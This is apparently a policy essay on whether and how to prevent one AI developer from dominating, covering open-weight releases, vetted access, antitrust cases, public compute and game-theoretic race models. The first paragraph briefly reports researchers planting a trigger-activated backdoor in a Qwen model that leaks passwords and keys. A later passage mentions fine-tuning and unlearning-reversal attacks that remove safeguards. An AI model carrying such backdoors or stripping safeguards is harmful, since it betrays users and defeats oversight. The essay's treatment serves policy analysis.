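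Scrutiny of weights has limits, though. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), researchers describe hiding a backdoor in a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that made it disclose passwords and keys when triggered. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in the same article that testing a model's behaviour can't confirm that it is the file its developer published. They also say that a system's risk depends on its use and surrounding safeguards as well as its openness.

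The defensive benefits are easier to demonstrate. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it had documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it had no access to sufficiently capable closed ones. Similarly, a hospital or small company may face attackers who can get a capable model, yet not be on any developer's list of approved users.

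The broadest argument is about power. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people are justifiably afraid of letting a few people create general AI and determine its values. Gatekeepers can also cut off access for reasons unrelated to misuse. The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API* describes a US directive in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, after which Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. The outlet is minor, but anyone who depends on a single supplier does risk losing access, and a downloaded copy removes that risk.

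Both camps have commercial interests. Z.ai, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, releases open weights. Anthropic, whose head of international business says that open models carry "more risk by definition", sells access to closed ones.

The case for releasing a model's weights is very strong when attackers already have something just as good, because the release then mostly helps everyone else. The case is weakest for the first model that gives attackers a seriously harmful new ability, but that is also when the leader's monopoly on the ability is most worrying. No rule about weights can avoid this conflict, though a developer can share other things.

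### Options between secrecy and release

| Option | How much dominance it prevents | How much misuse risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing only safety methods | Almost none | Very little, unless the methods also improve performance |
| Delaying the release of weights | As much as an immediate release, but later | The risk of full release, less whatever defenders fix in the meantime |
| Releasing weights without the dangerous skills | A lot for general abilities, none for the missing skills | Little, if the skills are hard to put back |
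| Vetted access | Little, because the developer stays in control | Little, and the developer can withdraw access |
| Disclosure to government alone | Some dominance by the company, but it may add to the government's | Little from outsiders, more from officials who abuse it |

Sharing safety methods is the easiest option to support, and Bostrom called it "unambiguously good" if it reveals little else. It could make a careless rival less dangerous, but it leaves the capability gap almost unchanged, so it does little to prevent one developer from dominating.

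In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to warn the owners of vulnerable software, but probably too short for most users to install the fixes. A longer delay gives more protection but makes it harder to catch up with the leader, since a model that would have been six months behind is nine months behind if its developer holds it back for three.

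Removing dangerous skills from models before release could avoid much of this risk. Tencent and Moonshot both reduced the offensive cyber abilities of models they released in late 2026. How long such limits last depends on the method. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist later tampering ten times as well as defences added after training. Tse and colleagues cite cases where researchers used as few as ten unrelated examples to undo methods meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Filtering should work better for virology, which is a fairly separate body of knowledge, than for hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. Even where filtering works, a user can give the model the missing documents.

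OpenAI and Anthropic chose vetted access for their most capable cyber models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts their continuing registration requirement with Z.ai's temporary one. Vetting lets some defenders start using a model before attackers do, and the developer can withdraw access if something goes wrong. But approved users still can't run the model independently or build its successor from the weights, and they may lose access if the developer changes its policy. The developer also learns who its users are and what they need. Because it keeps control of the model, a company could dominate while serving thousands of approved customers. A regulator could reduce the company's power by setting the admission rules and hearing appeals from people the company rejects.

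Keeping a model closed is also imperfect protection. Researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning service its developer offered. Thieves might also steal the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Telling only the government what a model can do adds very little misuse risk, and it gives someone outside the company a chance to intervene. Bostrom noted that it also makes nationalisation easier, because officials can see when and where to step in. Publishing the code makes nationalisation harder, because there is less left to seize. Telling only the government is therefore a good safeguard against a company's dominance, but a poor one if the government wants dominance for itself. Telling several governments,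 or a legislature as well as a ministry, would reduce that problem but make a leak more likely.

A further weakness of all these restrictions is that attackers need only one developer to release an equally capable model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern. In late 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. DeepSeek said in December that it might withhold any model at or beyond the frontier in a risky field unless it could document a safety margin, according to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

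If the leading Chinese developers do hold back their strongest models, attackers will have to wait longer for them, and so will everyone else who relies on downloads. The developers would still have their own models, so their leads over one another need not change, but the gap between a handful of companies and the rest of the world would grow.

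## Can competition law and public computing power keep rivals in the race?

Competition law can stop a leading AI developer from buying its rivals or cutting them off from customers and supplies, but it can do little about a lead that comes from better research. Rivals that acquire the leader's know-how still need compute, which governments can provide. Today's public computers are big enough for research and for training mid-sized models, but not for keeping up with the leaders year after year.

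### What can competition law reach?

| Conduct | How it could keep a leader ahead | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | The leader buys a rival, or a company its rivals rely on | Block the deal or attach conditions |
| Exclusive partnership | A cloud company reserves its chips for one developer | Ban the exclusive terms |
| Tying | A company favours buyers of its scarce product who also buy its other products | Make it stop linking the two |
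| Refusal to supply | A company stops selling rivals something they need | Occasionally, order it to sell |

A court can also order access as a remedy after a company has broken the law, much as the 1956 settlement opened Bell's patents.

Blocking mergers between leading developers does most to preserve the number of competitors. If quality follows a bell curve, going from five equally strong developers to four widens the expected gap between the best and the second best by about a tenth, and going from three to two widens it by a third. The merged company would also have more staff and chips than either developer had before.

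Tying matters in AI because the best chips are scarce. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the US Department of Justice (DOJ) has looked into whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Groq is a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025. A developer that gets its chips three months late could lose most of a four-month lead, even if it pays the same price as everyone else.

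### Why is a lead won by research mostly out of reach?

US law forbids monopolisation, which is different from having a monopoly. In the 1966 Grinnell case, the Supreme Court distinguished a company that wilfully acquires or maintains monopoly power from one that grows through a better product, business skill or luck. A developer that got two years ahead through research alone and then charged enormous prices would not break the law.

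MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google is appealing a ruling that it illegally monopolised online search. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The trial judge accepted that Google had built an excellent search engine, but ruled against it because of how it protected its position. This included paying Apple and others over $26 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine.

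EU law doesn't ban dominance either, but it puts more duties on a dominant company:

- Unfairly high prices can be illegal in the EU. In the United States a lawful monopolist can charge what it likes.
- US courts very rarely make a company deal with its rivals. EU courts can require it if rivals can't do without the product and a refusal would eliminate competition. In 2007 an EU court upheld an order that made Microsoft give rivals the information they needed to connect their servers to Windows.
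- The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms ("gatekeepers") without requiring proof of abuse. It covers cloud services and virtual assistants, but has no separate category for AI models.

Even in the EU, a regulator would struggle to make a leading developer hand over its weights or training methods. As long as several developers are within weeks or months of each other, rivals can compete without access to any one model. They could meet the legal test for access only if one model were so far ahead that nobody could compete without it, and by then its developer might already be dominant.

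A developer that keeps its best system to itself is even safer from competition claims. The US Supreme Court rejected a claim against the telephone company Verizon in 2004 partly because Verizon had not been selling the service at issue to the public. An AI company that uses its strongest model only for its own research is in a similar position. This is a serious gap in the law, because outsiders are also least likely to notice a lead that comes from an internal model.

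### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site hosts over three million models, so it is one of the main ways people outside the big developers get open weights. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the DOJ is looking into whether owning the site would give Nvidia control over a key channel for distributing AI. The DOJ had announced no challenge by early December, and Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

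Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would not need Nvidia chips to use Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) notes a worry that Nvidia could still make the models run fastest on its own hardware. A condition forbidding this would be hard to enforce, since a regulator would have to tell deliberate favouritism from ordinary engineering.

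Competition authorities have scrutinized Nvidia's deals. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it. Its $700 million purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps companies use their chips more efficiently, was below the EU's usual revenue threshold, but the European Commission reviewed it at Italy's request (*Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny*, Profit by Pakistan Today, 2024). The Commission cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024.

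A company can also get much of what a merger offers by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its engineers. Nvidia did this with Groq, and Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection in 2024. The UK's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger but cleared it.

### Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have large stakes in Anthropic. In Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024), the head of the UK competition authority called such deals an "interconnected web". The fear was that companies already dominant in cloud computing or search would use these deals to control the next technology too.

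Inquiries in the US and UK have not undone any of these partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained rights such as a share of revenue, a say in some decisions and a degree of exclusivity, and that developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. The staff raised concerns but did not bring a case. The UK competition authority looked at Amazon's and Alphabet's links with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI, and concluded by March 2025 that none was a merger it could investigate.

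Breaking up these partnerships could easily reduce competition. Anthropic needed billions of dollars of compute to challenge OpenAI and Google, and Amazon and Google supplied much of it. Without such investors, there might be fewer frontier developers.

Google's stake in Anthropic, which was 14% according to court filings in early 2025, is also the kind of link between rivals that Hanson recommended. With that stake, Google would lose $140 million as a shareholder for every $1 billion of profit it took from Anthropic. Hanson would count this as a way of sharing the winner's gains, but a competition authority would worry that it gives Google less reason to compete. The more useful rules would allow the investment but stop investors from demanding exclusivity or seeing a rival's secrets. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud contracts in October 2025, when the two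 companies renegotiated their partnership.

### What did the Google case open up?

The DOJ sued Google over search in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024 and chose the remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini AI app. He also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results, and to supply them with search results for a limited period. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and AI companies can be among the qualified competitors.

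Both sides have appealed, and the court will hear the appeals in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Google is contesting both the monopoly finding and the orders to share (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). The government wants to overturn the part of the ruling that lets Google keep paying Apple and others (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*).

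The details were still unsettled in November 2026, more than a year after the remedies ruling. A technical committee then told Mehta that Google could feasibly supply search results to generative AI companies while blocking "grounding", which means using search results to support a chatbot's answers. (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, describes the committee's advice.)

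Search data could help an AI company build a better search product, though it would help much less if the company couldn't use the results to ground its model's answers. But the order doesn't give rivals chips, weights or training methods, so it probably won't do much to narrow a gap in the models' underlying ability.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the maker of the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Elon Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained its own models on OpenAI's outputs, a practice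 known as distillation. So a legal duty to supply Cursor might also have given SpaceX a way to distill OpenAI's models.

Cursor would probably have had a weak legal case, because a court would have struggled to find that it needed direct supply from OpenAI to compete. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic promised more compute for its own models on Cursor. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that customers could still have reached OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

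On 2 December OpenAI reversed its decision to cut off access to its models for Cursor, now called Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new contract has stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Grok Build also gets OpenAI's newer models.

### Can a case finish before the lead does?

The Cursor dispute lasted about three months. The Google search case will have lasted more than six years by the time of the appeal hearing. Models have recently held first place for a median of seven weeks, and over 45 leads of that length would fit within the Google case.

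Other technology cases have been just as slow. Epic Games sued Apple over its App Store rules in 2020, and the Supreme Court will hear part of the dispute in January 2027, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. The European Commission fined Google in 2019 over advertising contracts the company used between 2006 and 2016. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports that the EU courts were still considering that fine in November 2026.

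A lawsuit is therefore nearly useless against a lead of a few months in model quality, but it can be worth bringing against longer-lasting advantages, such as control of chips, cloud services or the apps people use to reach AI.

Merger review is better suited to AI, because authorities can act before the deal closes. Emergency orders can also be quick. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would exclude rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend the terms that December. Such orders are more likely to be mistaken, because officials have to act before they have all the evidence.

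### How large are public computing facilities?

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes compute as a source of cumulative advantage. Companies with more of it train better models, attract more customers and use the revenue to pay for the next generation of models. Marciniak argues that competition policy is necessary but not enough, and that governments also need to build public research capacity.

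The table compares three public machines with xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest AI data centre in operation. The last three columns show how long each machine would take to repeat the final training of a well-known model, based on Epoch's compute estimates.

| Machine | AI chips | Power | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | About 5 MW | 1 month | 1 year | 7 years |
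| JUPITER, Germany (part-funded by the EU) | About 24,000 | About 16 MW | 1 week | 11 weeks | 20 months |
| Solstice, US (announced in 2025) | 100,000 | Perhaps 150–200 MW | Less than a day | 8 days | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, xAI | Perhaps 500,000 | About 946 MW | A few hours | 1–2 days | 12 days |

(These times assume that the whole machine works on one model at 40% of its top speed. The power figure for Solstice and the chip count for Colossus 2 assume 1.5–2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and the last two rows assume chips two and a half times as fast as those in the first two.)

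Germany's machine could therefore have trained Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models of early 2026, in about a week. This suggests that public computing power could help more developers stay within a year of the leaders.

In practice, no developer gets the whole machine, because public centres divide computing time among many projects, most of them in science. A project with 5% of JUPITER would need about 20 weeks for the same run. Developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other work, not for the final training of the models it released.

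The difference in spending is just as large. Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the £225 million that Isambard-AI cost in under four hours. The EU wants to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories" with over 100,000 advanced chips each, which the four companies would spend in less than 12 days.

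Computing facilities smaller than Colossus 2 are still useful. Academics and public testers can use them to check what leading developers claim about their models, and small firms can use them to adapt open-weight models. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot programme that started in 2024, gives researchers time on government machines and on computers that companies contribute.

To sustain a frontier rival, a government would have to give one or two developers most of a very large machine for several years and keep replacing its chips. Officials could use a gigafactory this way if they were willing to choose who gets it. If they divided it among hundreds of users, they would support much more research but probably no frontier developer.

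### Could governments open up private compute instead?

Private companies own most computing power, so a government could require cloud companies and chipmakers to serve outside developers on the same terms as their own AI teams. Railways and telephone companies have long had similar duties.

The EU has made a modest start. Its Data Act, most of which took effect in September 2025, makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers and bans switching fees from January 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should have gatekeeper duties.

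Equal terms would help most when chips are scarce, because a cloud company could not make outsiders wait longest. But the rule would need a fair way to divide the available chips. If each customer gets the same share of what it requests, everyone will request more than they need. A regulator would also have to decide whether a large customer's discount reflects lower costs or favouritism.

Even if every developer pays the same price for compute, one that can spend $40 billion still gets 20 times as much as one that can spend $2 billion. Access rules can protect a well-funded rival from a hostile supplier, but a poorly funded one needs subsidies or rich investors, and the richest investors in this market are often the cloud companies.

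### Does competition law stop developers from cooperating on safety?

The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. Customers and rivals who win such cases can recover three times their losses.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways developers could cooperate. They could test each other's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, pool compute for safety work, set common standards, or agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Reporting accidents is usually easy to defend under competition law, because it needn't reveal prices or plans. A joint pause is much riskier legally, because the companies would be agreeing to hold back their own products.

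Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may deter useful cooperation. There is little legal guidance. US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for views on new ones in early 2026, but AI Central found that they had issued no replacement by July.

The evidence that companies are holding back useful safety information is much weaker. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*). Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, also thinks the law already allows genuine work on safety.

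A 2014 policy statement supports this view for technical threats, explaining that companies can usually share information about cyber attacks without breaking competition law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, model abilities or release dates.

### Would an agreement to slow down be illegal?

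In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down until safety work could catch up. He said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that a court could treat a pacing agreement between developers as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

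A law on joint research offers companies only partial protection. If they register a joint project, courts must weigh its benefits against its harms, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses. A company facing $1 billion in proven losses would owe $1 billion instead of $3 billion. But Congress wrote the law for companies that do research together, and an agreement to do less research may fall outside it.

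Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says competition economists look at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the developers should have proposed common safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former DOJ official, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

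Clubic also describes a European case that suggests which agreements between rivals might break competition law. Several carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. By the same reasoning, AI developers should face less legal risk if they agree on a minimum level of testing than if they agree on a maximum.

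### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a version of it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress was still working on the final bill at the start of December.

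*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about something much broader, an exemption that would let them slow down together.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is suspicious of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argues that the regulations would keep challengers out and the exemption would let the established companies cooperate, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few "commercially aligned companies" write the rules.

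Their fear is reasonable even if the companies are sincere, because a cartel would want the same agreement. Suppose three developers each spend $40 billion a year to keep level with one another. If all three agree to halve their spending, they save a total of $60 billion a year and none falls behind, but customers wait longer for better models.

But the three would have trouble protecting their position if no one else slowed down. If they are four months ahead and work at half speed, a follower that keeps its old pace catches up in eight months, or later if it depends on copying them. The agreement would then reduce success variance, as Hanson wanted. It could entrench the leaders if regulations also held back the followers, or if every developer joined and slowed down equally, because everyone would keep their place.

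An exemption for sharing information about specific dangers is therefore much easier to justify than one for a joint slowdown. Congress could limit the information-sharing exemption to listed topics, open it to every developer, require officials to attend the meetings, and give it an expiry date. This approach has a precedent in 2020, when the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision during the pandemic.

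The DOJ can also review a planned collaboration and tell the companies whether it intends to sue. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Such a review is quicker than passing a law, but it doesn't stop customers, state governments or foreign authorities from suing.

A government could slow development without granting an exemption by setting the requirements itself. If a law required every developer to complete certain tests before training or releasing a more powerful model, they would all have to wait without agreeing among themselves to do so. Small developers would still need help paying for the tests. Otherwise, the law could protect the leaders, as Ferguson fears.

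## Does more competition make AI development less safe?

Probably the most serious objection to Hanson's proposal is that a developer can be more careful when it has a secure lead than when a rival is close behind. As Bostrom argued about openness, a leader may need its lead to finish safety work before a rival overtakes it. Any policy that narrows the gap between developers leaves less time for this work and could lead to a safety race, in which developers cut precautions to finish first.

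An AI developer typically holds first place for about seven weeks, so a company that adds two months of testing before a release can expect a rival to pass it in the meantime.

Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem. The models help work out when closer competition leads to less caution, and which assumption leads to that result. They don't estimate how dangerous AI is, because the probabilities in them follow from assumed numbers.

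### How does a lead buy caution?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

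Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader's precautions depend directly on the capability gap. Call the gap Δ:

1. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average.
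2. If the follower wins instead, it gets its own level of precautions. It is therefore willing to cut its precautions to (1 − *e*)*s*, but no further.
3. The leader stays in front only if its precautions exceed the follower's by no more than the gap, so *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* ≤ Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete precautions if the gap is at least as large as *e*.

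Suppose enmity is 0.5 and full precautions would take ten months. A developer three months ahead has a gap of 0.3, so it takes 60% of full precautions and the chance of disaster is 40%. If its lead shrinks to one month, it takes only 20% and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a five-month lead, it takes full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

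| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is visible, this happens because the best two teams are usually closer together, with an average gap of 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. Hanson wanted to narrow that gap, but here narrowing it leads directly to fewer precautions. Lower enmity always reduces the danger, which supports another item on his list, since firms that own shares in each other lose less when a rival wins.

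Development is safest when teams don't know how capable they are, because they can't tell whether they need to gamble. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones gamble, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak, so that a weak team wins. Adding teams makes that less likely, so it can reduce the risk. With capabilities ranging up to 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

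These results depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that assumption, a follower can turn certain defeat into certain victory by cutting its precautions slightly, so it has an unusually strong reason to cut them. Teams also choose their precautions only once, so no team can respond to a rival slowing down by doing the same.

### What if the best team doesn't always win?

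*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this set-up but adds luck. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. How much more likely depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead affects who wins. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 86% when it is 6, and almost always when it is 20.

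Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting precautions then buys a larger increase in the chance of winning.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, since the follower can't easily catch up and the leader doesn't need to hurry, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting precautions achieves little even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is safer than secrecy. When decisiveness is so high that a small advantage is nearly certain to win, public knowledge can be more dangerous. In one worked example with high enmity, it becomes more dangerous than secrecy above a decisiveness of about 6.

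Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missiles his country did not have. The United States believed it was far behind and built its own missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik. The United States, which really was close behind, hurried its delayed programme and launched a satellite less than four months later. The cases show that beliefs about a rival can change the pace of a race, but they are too few and too different from each other to test the prediction about decisiveness.

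Nobody has measured the decisiveness of AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one in predictable steps, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Much recent progress in AI has come from training larger versions of known designs, which points to high decisiveness. But even a single company's models vary enormously in how efficiently they use compute, which suggests that luck still matters.

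Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which even the loser can cause a disaster, for example by running its own risky tests. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Their precautions fall to 55% of what they would be if only the winner's mattered, assuming that neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and the two contribute equally to safety. This version probably fits AI better, because a developer in third place can also train a system that it can't control.

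However, a wide gap isn't always safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, examines when they deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. In the model, a moderately hostile follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 version of this work, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. A government that regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe may deploy the technology unsafely rather than let the rival win.

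### Do more firms leave less for safety?

Precautions take money, staff and compute as well as time. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI.

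When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Each firm keeps the benefit of its own speed, but everyone suffers if the winner has been careless.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that firms expect to gain from AGI on average only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they expect to lose but still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, explains that a firm that stays out would suffer from a disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win.

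For example, suppose AGI is worth $10 billion to the firm that builds it, a disaster would cost every firm $100 billion, and the chance of disaster is 20%. A firm that stays out while two others race expects to lose $20 billion. If it joins as a third equal competitor and doesn't change the risk, it has a one-in-three chance of the prize and expects to lose about $17.3 billion. Joining is better for the firm, though all three would be better off if nobody raced. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the model.)

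Giving each firm more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner, but it makes a disaster less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number and more likely when it is above. When there are few firms, each can spend the extra resources on both speed and safety. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three, therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Using public compute to bring more rivals to the frontier would be nearly the opposite policy.

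Assuming a fixed pool of resources makes the effect of extra firms easy to see, but new entrants may bring in money that would not otherwise have gone to AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) let every developer keep its own compute as others entered, and still found that more developers meant more danger. The chance of disaster was 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan fitted the model to an assumed 75% chance for three developers, so only the comparison between the figures is informative. That comparison also depends on how much early arrival improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. When Gan halved that effect, the figure for three developers fell from 75% to 49%.

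### Could fear of disaster hold rivals back?

Fudenberg and Koh reached a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, largely because their two firms can react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is beyond what current safety knowledge can handle. It could then happen at any time, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

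The outcome depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a year at full speed doubles a firm's profit, a year of its rival's progress at full speed cuts that profit by 29%, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far a firm goes beyond the safe level. The formulas of Fudenberg and Koh then give three cases:

- If the chance of disaster beyond the safe level is under 16% a year, both firms race. Either could gain by abandoning a slow pace.
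- Between 16% and 29%, both racing and restraint are stable. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 29%, permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, since firms give up less by waiting for it. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to about 7% and 13%.

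In this model, developers can hold back without a large lead. A leader that has reached the safe level can advance only as fast as safety research allows while its rival catches up, and both then continue at that pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races were the most dangerous because teams could not respond to each other. When firms can respond, two equal rivals may both hold back because each knows that if it sped up, the other would too.

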